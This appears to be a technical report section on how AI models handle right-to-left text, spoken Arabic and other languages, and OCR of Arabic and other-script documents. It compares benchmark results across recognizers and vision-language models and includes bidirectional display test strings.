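Code should stay left-to-right, both in separate blocks and inside sentences. For code that contains Arabic or Hebrew names, the annex recommends treating each name as a separate segment and showing the segments in a consistent order. Software that draws Arabic also needs a suitable font and a text-shaping program to select and join the letter forms. SHAP-RTL draws its labels as images, so users can't search them and screen readers can't read them. Matplotlib 3.11 avoids this problem for Arabic and Persian.

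Copied text needs a separate check, because plain text has no markup. According to the annex, programs should replace the markup with invisible characters when a user copies text, but most don't. A reply that looks right in the chat may therefore look wrong when pasted into an email.

Reversing the whole interface would create new errors. Goldenberg and Tractinsky found a Hebrew shopping site that had flipped an image containing a headline, making the letters unreadable. They also reviewed 32 interface elements, such as sliders and star ratings, that popular Hebrew sites displayed in both directions, and found no specific design guidance for 20 of them. One element in their survey of 234 Hebrew speakers could mean "buy two, get three free" or "buy three, get two free", depending on where the reader started.

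### Test strings

Testers can use the strings below after replacing the capitals with Arabic words. The restaurant line belongs in an English reply and the others in an Arabic one. Testers should try each string as a user's message and as part of the assistant's reply, then again after copying it into another program.

| What it tests | Stored text | Correct display | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
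| Latin word first, with punctuation | `api DOES NOT WORK?` | `?KROW TON SEOD api` | `api KROW TON SEOD?` |
| Phone number | `CALL 555-0199 NOW` | `WON 555-0199 LLAC` | `WON 0199-555 LLAC` |
| Numbered list | `1. PRESS ctrl+s` | `ctrl+s SSERP .1` | `1. SSERP ctrl+s` |
| Items in sequence | `LEARN python, java` | `java ,python NRAEL` | `python, java NRAEL` |
| Arabic name in English text | `PIZZA HOUSE - 5 reviews` | `ESUOH AZZIP - 5 reviews` | `5 - ESUOH AZZIP reviews` |
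| Table | `NAME` in the first column, `PRICE` in the second | `EMAN` on the right | `EMAN` on the left |
| Link | `SEE example.com/help/ FIRST` | `TSRIF example.com/help/ EES` | `TSRIF /example.com/help EES` |
| Code in a sentence | `USE print()` | `print() ESU` | `()print ESU` |
| Code block | `cd /tmp/` | `cd /tmp/` | `/cd /tmp` |

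## How much accuracy is lost when people speak instead of type?

Speaking avoids the problems of spelling, script and text direction, but the assistant has to work out which words the user said. In October 2026, five commercial speech recognizers got about 7 or 8 words in 100 wrong in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), and between 13 and 34 in dialects from Egypt, the Gulf and the Levant. Many of these errors don't change the assistant's answer. But some models that take audio directly do worse on a spoken question than on the same question typed, even when the recording is clear.

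### How to count recognition errors

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually said

Suppose a user asks "Does the pharmacy open before ten?", which is six words.

| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| does the pharmacy open before ten | None | 0% |
| the pharmacy opens before ten | One missing, one wrong | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% |
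| does the pharmacy open before two | One wrong | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% |
| does the pharmacy open before ten, then "before ten" five more times | Ten added | 10 ÷ 6 = 167% |

The transcript with "two" has only one error, but that error would lead an assistant to answer about the wrong time. Most assistants would understand the transcript with "opens", although its error rate is twice as high.

Word error rate (WER) is the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100% when a recognizer adds words that nobody said. Many recognizers write a transcript one token at a time, as a language model does, and sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. *PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), a set of 16 Persian audio tasks, reports an average WER of 889% for a version of Google's Gemma 3n, but a median of only 50%. About 13% of the transcripts contained loops,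 and the average fell to 58% once the researchers removed the repeats.

Arabic transcripts also contain loops, where the recognizer repeats a phrase over and over. Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026), in *Sada-ASR*, tested twelve recognizers and cut every long run of a repeated phrase to ten copies. This alone lowered the word error rate of Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe from 20.0% to 16.1%. An average word error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers treated loops.

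### When a different spelling counts as an error

Testers usually compare a transcript with a single human-written reference. This works fairly well for MSA, but the dialects have no fixed spelling, so two correct transcripts of the same speech can differ.

The Lebanese word for "a lot", *ktir*, can be spelled كتير, as it sounds, or كثير, as in MSA. The reference transcripts in the test by Khaled and colleagues use كتير. Their own recognizer, Sada-ASR, wrote كثير 265 times, and each counted as an error. Its WER on Lebanese speech was 1.91 points higher than that of Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2. When the researchers treated a few such pairs of letters as equal, the difference shrank to 0.51 points, which could be due to chance.

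Some small differences do change the meaning. Sada-ASR also dropped a letter from the Lebanese for "he becomes", which turned it into "I become".

Word structure also makes Arabic look worse on word error rate (WER). The word وسيكتبونها ("and they will write it") has ten letters, and one wrong letter gives a WER of 100%, though the character error rate (CER) is only 10%. One wrong letter in the five-word English translation gives a WER of 20%.

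Testers can reduce the problem by ignoring vowel marks, treating common letter variants as the same, and collecting more than one reference transcript for each recording. MGB-3, an Egyptian test set, has four for this reason. Reporting CER beside WER also helps. In *ALMIEYAR*, a 2026 test of 17 dialects by Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, one older model got most words wrong, but often by a letter or two, so its WER was 79% while its CER was only 29%.

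### Is it the dialect, the accent or the recording?

Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) combined 31 collections of Arabic speech into one framework, Arab Voices, and tested 14 models on it. The table shows the word error rate (WER) for three of those models and the main source of the test audio.

| Variety | Main source of audio | omniASR-LLM-7B-v2 | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
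| MSA | YouTube | 10.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Levantine | YouTube | 23.5% | 23.8% | 32.5% |
| Egyptian | YouTube | 34.8% | 68.6% | 35.7% |
| Gulf | Phone calls | 68.4% | 53.7% | 105.1% |
| Iraqi (Mesopotamian) | Phone calls | 73.9% | 71.2% | 119.9% |
| Algerian | YouTube | 86.3% | 82.6% | 116.9% |
| Moroccan | YouTube | 103.8% | 99.3% | 120.4% |

The omniASR model had the lowest word error rate (WER) in Modern Standard Arabic, but its WER in Iraqi Arabic was seven times as high. On a separate development set with less than half an hour of Iraqi speech, its WER was 58.2%, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain.

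The comparison also mixes dialect with recording quality. About 90% of the Iraqi test audio comes from phone calls, which have less audio detail and more casual speech than YouTube soundtracks. The Gulf results suggest that phone calls are harder to transcribe. The omniASR model had a WER of 29% on Kuwaiti recordings and 46% on Emirati ones, but 68% on the whole Gulf test, which is about 70% phone calls.

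Phone quality can't explain the Algerian and Moroccan results, though, because most of that audio also comes from YouTube. Something about the speech itself or its spelling must cause much of the gap for these dialects.

Accent alone seems to play a small part. For *Bulbul* (Ashraf, Alansari and colleagues, 2026), 275 people from 11 Arab countries recorded sentences in their own dialects, and some also recorded formal Arabic (MSA and the older classical language) with their regional accents. The researchers asked everyone to avoid background noise. The best of 12 models, another 7-billion-parameter omniASR model, had an average WER of 41.7% on the dialects and 13.3% on accented formal Arabic.

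| Speakers from | Dialect | Formal Arabic with a local accent |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 56.1% | 8.9% |
| Sudan | 56.5% | 21.6% |
| Yemen | 54.5% | 9.4% |
| Syria | 52.1% | 8.1% |
| Egypt | 40.2% | 12.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Palestine | 17.8% | 10.2% |

A speech recognizer that works well when an Algerian reads the news may fail when the same person talks to a friend. Some of the difference in accuracy probably comes from spelling, which varies much more in dialect than in formal Arabic. The formal recordings also come from few speakers, and Ashraf and colleagues made them under different conditions from the dialect recordings.

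The dialect results may overstate accuracy for some countries. In seven of them, including Algeria and Egypt, the sentences use a "white dialect", a neutral form of speech that avoids very local words and borrows from MSA. Most of the Palestinian sentences are about the economy, which limits the vocabulary and may explain the low error rate.

*ALMIEYAR* shows that a broad dialect label can hide large differences in accuracy. Ghahroodi and colleagues asked speakers to describe pictures of local food, markets, festivals and other subjects in their own words. The recordings are new, so no model could have been trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe did best, with an average word error rate (WER) of about 35%. Across the test, error rates differed by up to 16.8 points among the North African dialects and up to 12.8 among the Gulf dialects.

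The order of the dialects also differs from that in Arab Voices. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 47.5% on Iraqi and Ahwazi, the Arabic of south-western Iran, compared with 119.9% on Iraqi in Arab Voices. On Egyptian, its WER was higher than in Arab Voices, at 56.8% compared with 35.7%. The speakers, topics and recordings can evidently affect WER as much as the dialect does.

*ALMIEYAR* has only about 50 minutes of speech per dialect, and a typical speaker recorded about that much, so some dialects may be represented by very few speakers. The speakers made the reference transcripts by correcting automatic ones, which could favour recognizers that spell words the way the original transcription software did.

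### Commercial recognizers in late 2026

Khaled and colleagues provide more recent figures for paid services. They measured all twelve systems in October 2026 on 120 hours of speech in MSA and eight dialects. They work for EchoNova, which sells Sada-ASR, so their comparison is better evidence of how each system's results vary by dialect than of which system is best.

| Variety | Sada-ASR | MAI-Transcribe-2 | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | OpenAI gpt-transcribe | Whisper large-v3 |
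|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
| Egyptian | 9.5% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 28.1% |
| Saudi | 14.7% | 16.9% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 31.1% |
| Emirati | 18.6% | 20.2% | 24.9% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Syrian | 20.2% | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 39.6% |
| Lebanese | 25.0% | 23.1% | 31.7% | 30.4% | 45.4% |

Every system in the table did best in MSA and worst in Lebanese. Sada-ASR, the winning system, had lower error rates than MAI-Transcribe-2 but a larger relative gap between MSA and dialect. Its average WER across the eight dialects was 3.0 times its MSA WER, compared with 2.6 times for MAI-Transcribe-2.

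Transcription style accounts for part of Sada-ASR's lead. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 writes numbers as digits, while the reference transcripts often spell them out. Users can't turn this off. Over the whole test, Sada-ASR's word error rate was 1.83 points lower than MAI-Transcribe-2's, but on recordings without numbers or Latin letters, it was only 0.74 points lower. EchoNova has released 20 hours of the test with its scoring code, so other researchers can check some of the results.

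The test contains no North African, Iraqi, Sudanese or Yemeni speech. Khaled and colleagues also ran Sada-ASR on Casablanca, a public set of YouTube recordings from eight countries, including Algeria, Morocco, Mauritania and Yemen. Sada-ASR's word error rate was 41.7% on Casablanca, compared with 4.0% on a public set of sentences that volunteers read aloud. Recognition has improved a great deal, but a low average error rate on one test does not guarantee a low error rate for callers from another region.

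### How often does an error change the answer?

In *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) measured how speaking questions instead of typing them affects answers in Telugu, a language of southern India. They took 2,001 short questions from YouTube quiz videos and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash as text, as audio and as transcripts from two speech recognizers. Gemini also scored the answers from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully correct). On a sample of 400 answers, its scores agreed fairly closely with those of five Telugu speakers, though they were slightly stricter.

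| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 |
| Transcript with a WER of 30% | 3.40 |
| Audio | 3.28 |
| Transcript with a WER of 35% | 3.09 |

Even when nearly a third of the words in the transcripts were wrong, the average score fell by only 0.23 points. With the better transcripts, the score stayed the same on 83% of questions, fell on 12% and rose on 5%.

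Mishearing a single word can change the question. When a model was asked in text for the state fruit of Telangana, it correctly answered "mango". When it received the question as audio, it named Bathukamma, a festival, apparently because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike. In another case, a recognizer replaced the word for "ringworm", and the model said the cause was heat instead of fungus. If an assistant repeated the question in its answer, the user would have a chance to notice such a mistake.

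With audio, scores fell on 21% of the questions and rose on 13%. Some of these changes are probably variation between answers, since asking the questions in a human English translation lowered 19% of the scores and raised 16%, with little effect on the average.

How much accuracy is lost with speech also depends on the task. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues compared Persian text and audio input using Qwen3-Omni, an open model that accepts both. The scores below are out of 100.

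| Task | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | 97.8 | 92.2 |
| Questions about short stories | 92.0 | 78.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge and logic | 59.4 | 40.2 |
| Identifying what a user wants | 78.7 | 46.1 |
| Finding names, dates and similar details | 36.8 | 13.6 |
| Identifying the metre of a poem | 10.2 | 19.6 |

Identifying what a user wants, a basic job for a voice assistant, had the largest loss of accuracy of all the tasks. A single wrong word can matter more in a short command than in a long passage, which gives the model far more chances to pick up the relevant fact.

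Poetry is an exception because the short vowels determine the metre, and a recitation includes them while Persian writing leaves them out. Even so, the model chose the correct metre from ten options only about one time in five.

Text-to-speech software produced the recordings for the multiple-choice questions and the user requests. Real speakers hesitate and pronounce words less evenly, so the losses in everyday use may differ.

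### Why clear speech can still lead to worse answers

Transcription errors don't explain all of these losses. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues found that how accurately a model transcribed a multiple-choice question was only weakly related to whether it answered correctly. Part of the difficulty seems to be using the words after recognizing them.

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the accuracy loss inside four open models. They gave each model the same questions as text and as speech. The recordings were clear, and a separate recognizer transcribed a sample of them with an average word error rate (WER) below 5%.

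On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% with text and 59.9% with speech. Most of the gap came from puzzles in which people make claims about who is lying. In a closer test, the model solved 90% of these as text and 52% as speech, but it solved 58% of the navigation puzzles in both formats. The gap depends heavily on the kind of reasoning, and long chains of statements seem especially hard to follow in audio.

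The researchers then compared the model's internal calculations for the spoken and text versions of each question. These became similar in the middle layers, which suggests that the model had extracted much the same content from both. They differed in the last six layers, where the model selects its answer. For the 233 of 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly only as text, the right answer had a clearer lead over the other answers in the text version.

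Attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, was also more spread out for speech. In the last layers, 90% of the attention was typically spread over 3.7 times as many tokens for speech as for text. When Hsu and colleagues changed the attention but not the recording, the gap between the competing answers also changed, though not necessarily in favour of the right one. Shortening the audio or merging some of its tokens corrected some of the mistakes.

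This explanation does not fit Qwen2-Audio. Its representations of speech and text were still quite different in the middle layers, so the problem began earlier.

### Transcribe first, or use the audio directly?

A cascade transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model. The model then does not have to reason over audio, but transcription adds errors. Hsu and colleagues tried both a cascade and direct audio input with Qwen2.5-Omni.

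| Test | Typed text | Direct audio | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 72.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| Exam questions (SpeechMMLU) | 73.5% | 70.2% | 59.2% |

The cascade recovered more than half of the loss on the reasoning problems but did much worse on the exam. Mishearing is unlikely to be the main reason, since the word error rate on a sample of the exam recordings was only 3.3%. Hsu and colleagues warn that a cascade also changes the form of the question the model receives. For example, a transcript may run the question and its answer options together.

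In Telugu, which design scored higher depended on the recognizer. The cascade scored slightly higher than direct audio when the recognizer's WER was 30%, and lower when it was 35%. The WER at which the two designs score the same will differ for other models and languages.

Translating the transcript into English before answering lowered scores further. Even with the better recognizer, the average score fell from 3.40 to between 2.51 and 2.80, depending on the translation software. A developer who adds this step because the language model is strongest in English could end up with worse answers.

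Direct audio can have a large advantage for dialects. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, used only standard German examples to train models to sort requests such as "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday" into ten types. They then tested the models on standard German and Bavarian recordings by one person who speaks both.

| Input | Standard German | Bavarian |
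|---|---|---|
| Typed text (average of four models) | 81.8% | 58.8% |
| Cascade with Whisper large-v3 | 80.8% | 61.4% |
| Direct audio with Whisper large-v3 | 82.7% | 72.5% |

In standard German, direct audio, the cascade and typing were nearly equal. In Bavarian, direct audio was 11 points better than the cascade and almost 14 points better than typing. Across the models that Blaschke and colleagues could compare, direct audio's lead over the cascade in Bavarian ranged from 5.6 to 17.9 points. Bavarian spelling varies, so a text model receives unfamiliar strings of letters, while the spoken words still sound similar to standard German.

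A cascade also did well when the recognizer transcribed dialect into standard German. On a Swiss German topic identification test, the cascade with Whisper large-v3 was right 52.7% of the time, compared with averages of 43.7% for models that read the written dialect and 54.0% for models that read standard German.

Arabic recognizers that replace dialect words with MSA might help a language model in the same way. Sada-ASR often does this with Lebanese, writing the MSA word for "this" or "we" instead of the local one. Each replacement counts as an error in WER, so the recognizer with the lowest WER is not necessarily the best first stage for an assistant. However, the German study used small models trained for sorting tasks, and a large assistant may handle written dialect better and gain less from the rewriting.

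Direct audio also works better when the answer depends on how someone speaks. On an English test that includes stress, pauses and emotion, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with audio than with text alone. Some of this gap came from differences in how the model formatted its answers.

The evidence so far favors a cascade for standard speech, for difficult reasoning and when the recognizer makes few errors. Direct audio seems more promising for dialects that recognizers handle badly and for questions about tone. None of these comparisons measured answers to spoken Arabic or included GPT‑Live, ChatGPT's current voice model.

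### Mixed languages and natural speech

Many Arabic speakers switch to English or French within a sentence. Sullivan and colleagues describe a collection of Emirati podcasts in which 36% of the material mixes Arabic and English. The evidence on how this switching affects recognition is weak, partly because it is again unclear what should count as an error. Khaled and colleagues found that MAI-Transcribe-2 wrote the English word "so" in Latin letters 44 times where the Lebanese reference transcript had it in Arabic letters. Each instance counted as an error, even though the system had recognized the word.

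In *PARSA-Bench*, Qwen3-Omni scored 93 out of 100 at detecting whether a Persian recording contained English words. But all the mixed recordings came from YouTube and all the purely Persian ones came from a collection of read sentences, so the model may have partly relied on differences in sound between the two sources. The task also doesn't require the model to transcribe the English words correctly.

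People also repeat words and restart sentences when they speak. Sada-ASR tends to leave out these repetitions and false starts, which raises its WER because the reference transcripts include them. The shorter transcript might well be easier for a language model to use, but a false start can matter, as when a caller corrects a date halfway through a sentence.

The comparisons above use the same wording for text and speech, so they don't measure what happens when someone phrases a spoken request more loosely than a typed one. To include that effect, a tester would have to give people a task, such as changing a delivery address, and let each person ask in their own words, once by voice and once by keyboard.

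## How well do assistants read photos, scans and PDFs in other scripts?

On clean printed pages, the best models now read Arabic almost as well as English. They do worse on photographs, handwriting and tables, and some smaller models that read English well can hardly read Arabic. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, may also replace words it can't read with others that fit the sentence.

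### Stored text or page image

An assistant that takes the stored text of a word-processed PDF instead of looking at the page can't misread a letter, but it gets little structure. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a PDF records characters and their positions but not which ones form a heading or a paragraph. The extraction software must infer the columns and rows from the positions. If it assumes that every page starts on the left, it puts the columns of an Arabic newspaper in the wrong order.

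Arabic PDFs can also store letters by their display shapes or in visual order, so three files could show the word قبل ("before") identically but store it differently.

| What the file stores | Characters in order | What a program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Basic letters in reading order | q, b, l | قبل, "before" |
| Display shapes in reading order | initial q, middle b, final l | Three different characters that look like قبل |
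| Basic letters in visual order | l, b, q | لبق, "tactful" |

A search for قبل misses the display shapes unless the software first converts them to basic letters. Unicode defines this conversion, so the fault is fairly easy to fix. Visual order is harder to fix. Reversing every line would also reverse the numbers, which were already in the right order, so 2026 would become 6202. A spelling check may also miss the problem, since لبق, which is قبل reversed, is a real word.

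Reading the page image avoids these faults, but the model then has to recognize every letter and choose the reading order itself.

An assistant such as Claude, which receives both the image and the stored text, should benefit when the text is good, but bad text can do harm. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (Farazi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, on images of handwritten Arabic lines. Its character error rate was 70.4% from the images alone. Adding a rough transcript from Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, lowered the rate to 60.6%, but adding the transcript of a different line raised it to 81.6%. The experiment used difficult manuscripts and an old model, and a current assistant may be better at ignoring a faulty text layer.

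### Small dots and vowel marks

Rangapur and colleagues measured how much small text gets lost before it reaches the language model. They used Qwen3.5-4B, the base model for their document reader, OCRia-1. Each image token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. At 150 dots per inch, that square holds three or four characters of ordinary 10-point text, but about twenty of 4-point text.

A simple classifier trained to name a character from the image encoder's output was right 82% of the time when the page had 3,796 tokens, 40% with 1,024 tokens and 11% with 144 tokens, which is close to guessing. This loss of detail is likely to affect Arabic more than English, because Arabic uses dots to distinguish letters.

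Vision-language models in particular have trouble with vowel marks. On the handwritten lines, Qwen2.5-VL's error rate rose from 70.4% to 86.7% when Farazi and colleagues included the marks in scoring. Tesseract's rate barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.6%, but only because it hardly ever writes vowel marks. Many testers remove the marks before scoring, which makes sense for news or business letters but would hide serious errors in a Quranic text or a children's book.

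Cleaning up the image first does not always help. Sharpening the lines reduced Qwen2.5-VL's error rate to 67.2%, but removing visual noise raised it to 72.4%, and converting the lines to black and white raised it to 72.8%. Farazi and colleagues suggest that such processing can erase dots and thin strokes.

Vision-language models may partly make up for unclear dots by using context. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested OCR systems on 3,197 lines from 15 Arabic books printed in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Their published error counts imply that five vision-language models confused dots in about 13 to 22 words per thousand. Kraken, an OCR program trained on similar books, did so in about 23, even though it made less than half as many errors overall. Part of the difference arises because a word that a model replaced entirely doesn't count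 as a dot error.

### Arabic documents in early 2025

*KITAB-Bench* (Heakl, Sohail and colleagues, February 2025) tests Arabic document reading with 8,809 items across nine tasks: recognizing text in images, finding lines, reading lines, analysing page layout, extracting tables, converting whole PDFs, extracting data from charts, converting diagrams, and answering questions about pictures.

The tests covered three commercial models, three open models with 7 billion parameters, several OCR programs and some specialized layout tools. The table shows results for four of these systems. Lower is better for the error rate, and higher for everything else.

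| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | AIN 7B | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition (CER) | 31% | 13% | 20% | 54% |
| Table structure (out of 100) | 86 | 83 | 76 | 28 to 39 |
| Whole PDFs (out of 100) | 65 | 66 | 53 | 53 |
| Chart data (out of 100) | 69 | 71 | 67 | – |
| Picture questions | 69% | 68% | 70% | – |

AIN, an open model made for Arabic, came close to the commercial models on several tasks. Tesseract's table score depended on the software used with it.

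The PDF score is the average of a text score and a table score. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 83 on standalone tables but only 56 on tables inside PDFs, where it also had to process the rest of the page. The PDFs were probably harder too, because software generated many of the standalone tables, while Heakl and colleagues chose 33 real PDFs with merged cells, watermarks and handwritten notes.

### Clean pages and photographs

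*MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) uses 850 pages in 17 languages, each tested both as a clean image and in photographs. The researchers printed the pages or displayed them on a screen, then photographed each one three times, twice indoors and once outdoors. Some sheets were bent or wrinkled, and some photographs had shadows, glare or an odd angle.

Each system had to convert the pages into text, tables and formulas. The scores below are out of 100, and the language scores combine clean pages and photographs.

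| System | Clean pages | Photographs | English | Arabic | All Latin-script languages | All other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 84.1 |
| dots.mocr | 90.5 | 77.2 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 87.4 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 74.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 75.8 | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 80.6 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 66.2 |
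| GPT-5.2 | 85.6 | 63.0 | 79.4 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 61.1 |
| GLM-OCR | 77.9 | 63.7 | 84.5 | 21.7 | 78.7 | 54.3 |
| MinerU2.5 | 61.9 | 40.8 | 78.4 | 1.3 | 63.0 | 27.4 |

On average across all the systems, scores were 17.8 points lower on photographs than on clean pages, and 14.0 points lower in non-Latin scripts than in Latin script. The systems differed widely. Gemini 3 Pro lost 5 points on photographs and GPT-5.2 lost almost 23, although the two were within 5 points of each other on clean pages.

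MinerU2.5 could not read the Arabic letters, but it could evidently locate the text on the page. In a separate test of finding text areas on clean pages, it scored 89 on Arabic and 85 on English.

Each language was tested on different pages, so the scores give only a rough comparison between languages. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher in Arabic than in French (82.7) or Spanish (83.4), but this may only be because the French and Spanish pages were harder. The English set includes pages chosen from an older test for their difficulty. The reference transcripts could also slightly favour some systems, because Li and colleagues used several of the models to draft them, including Gemini 3 Pro for passages where the others disagreed. People then corrected the drafts.

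Other scripts have their own typical errors. In Hindi, models dropped vowel signs. In Thai, which has no spaces between words, they inserted spaces in the middle of words. In Russian, they replaced Cyrillic letters with Latin ones that look identical, an error that readers can't see but that can make a search fail.

*MUDIDI* (Setiawan, Khishigsuren and colleagues, June 2026) tested a wider range of scripts, using scanned pages from 30 dictionaries in 20 scripts, including old and endangered languages. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well here, outperforming specialized document readers in most of the scripts.

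### Columns and tables

Arabic readers start with the column on the right. Li and colleagues found that PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and an earlier version of dots.mocr often started on the left on two-column pages. Every word in the transcript may then be correct, but the second half of an article comes before the first. An assistant that summarizes the transcript could mistake the middle of an argument for its beginning.

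A system can reverse the order of a table's columns without causing errors as long as the headings move with the values. If it reverses only the headings or only the values, a price can end up under "quantity". Rangapur and colleagues note that a value under the wrong heading leads to a wrong answer, "although the table still looks well formed".

Results for the OCRia-1 system show that tables remain difficult in some languages. Its developers tested it on PulseBench-Tab, a set of 1,820 tables in nine languages, and released the results in October 2026. Each score measures how closely the cells in a system's output match those in the correct table, with 1 for a perfect copy. OCRia-1 had the highest average of the nine systems compared, at 0.84. It scored 0.86 to 0.90 in French, Chinese, Spanish, Russian and English, but only 0.70 to 0.77 in Arabic, Greek and Korean.

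Writing direction can't explain this pattern, because Greek and Korean run from left to right. Using a non-Latin script doesn't explain it on its own either, since Russian and Chinese did well. A shortage of training examples is a more plausible explanation. OCRia-1 was trained on about 83,000 real pages, and only 2,447 of them came from the collection that supplied its Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Persian tables. Chinese may have done better because the underlying Qwen model, made by a Chinese company, had probably already been trained on many Chinese documents. The test tables also differ between languages, which may account for some of the gap.

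### OCR services in October 2026

An organization with an archive to digitize may use an OCR service instead of a general assistant. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) compared ten systems on 315 pages. The table shows the average character error rate (CER) for three cloud services and for two programs that run on a user's own computer.

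| Type of page | Datalab | Azure Document Intelligence | Google Document AI | Surya | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English print | 6.7% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| French print | 8.1% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| Arabic print | 12.9% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 20.3% | 36.8% |
| Arabic handwriting | 17.0% | 17.1% | 17.7% | 25.1% | 75.9% |
| Arabic manuscripts | 22.5% | 34.2% | 33.9% | 38.1% | 87.4% |
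| Arabic calligraphy | 39.9% | 61.0% | 54.4% | 63.9% | 94.4% |
| English tables | 34.7% | 40.2% | 31.6% | 35.6% | 39.5% |
| French tables | 9.8% | 4.9% | 10.8% | 11.8% | 19.0% |
| Arabic tables | 32.7% | 17.3% | 41.0% | 37.4% | 32.2% |

The cloud services had two to four times the error rate on Arabic print that they had on English print. Tables don't follow this pattern, and Azure did much better on the Arabic tables than on the English ones. There were only ten English table pages, so a few bad results could have a large effect.

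The percentages measure disagreement with another model. Most of the pages had no human transcript, so Alsubhi and colleagues used transcripts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the reference. They chose this model partly because it can reconstruct damaged text. If Gemini filled in a faded word and an OCR service left a gap, the gap counted as an error, even if Gemini's word was wrong. The figures for manuscripts and calligraphy are therefore the least reliable.

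Content can also be missing or disconnected despite a low CER. On 31% of the table pages, the system olmOCR 2 returned less than half of the reference text. Another system might copy every number but separate the numbers from their row labels, which would barely raise the CER.

An assistant reading Arabic mathematics can change the symbols without changing their meaning. Alsubhi and colleagues made ten expressions with Arabic-Indic digits and Arabic letters as variables, so in this case they knew the correct answers. Azure kept every symbol in eight of the ten, Google Document AI in seven and Gemini in three. Gemini had the right numerical values in eight, but often wrote them in European digits. That substitution is fine for solving an equation but not for making a faithful copy, and a search for the original digits may fail.

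On a real page of Arabic mathematics, Surya and olmOCR 2 both scored 99.3% even though each had replaced an Arabic variable with a Latin letter. The page had more than a hundred symbols, so one substitution made little difference to the score.

### Fluent text that is not on the page

Suppose a contract says payment is due قبل ("before") the tenth of the month. An OCR program that misreads the dot may write قيل ("it was said"), and the sentence no longer makes sense. A vision-language model might instead write بعد ("after"). That sentence still makes sense, so the user has no reason to check it against the page.

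A vision-language model generates each token based on both the image and the text it has already written. If a word is hard to read, the model can output a word that often occurs in similar sentences. Traditional OCR programs also learn some language patterns, but they rely much more on the shapes on the page.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this difference by scrambling letters in Arabic texts and making clean images of the results. A system that reads each letter accurately should copy the nonsense exactly, while one that depends on familiar words is likely to make more mistakes. The table compares the median CER on scanned books with the median rise in CER, in percentage points, when the researchers scrambled the letters as much as possible.

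| System | Type | CER on scanned books | Rise with scrambled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | Traditional OCR | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 24.6% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Vision-language model | 11.3% | 10.6 |
| olmOCR 2 | Vision-language model | 10.5% | 11.3 |
| LightOnOCR | Vision-language model | 15.4% | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Vision-language model | 20.8% | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language model | 17.6% | 26.2 |

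Tesseract made more errors on real books than any of the vision-language models, yet scrambling affected it less. Accuracy on ordinary text therefore doesn't measure how much a system depends on expected words. Changing only the order of the words raised error rates by less than 2 points.

The models may have corrected the scrambled words, or they may have had trouble reading the unusual letter sequences. Scrambling also changes the shapes of the Arabic letters, but Karamolegkou and colleagues found that these changes did not consistently explain the errors.

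Another test gives more direct evidence of guessing. The researchers compared the probability three of the models assigned to each token with and without the image. In Arabic, a model's output tended to depend less on the image when it replaced a whole word with a plausible one than when it misread a letter or two. In ancient Greek, the result varied by model.

Asking a language model to correct the transcript does not reliably fix it. When the model received only the text, its corrections made the Arabic transcripts worse for six of the seven systems. Without the image, the model can make a sentence more fluent but can't check it against the page.

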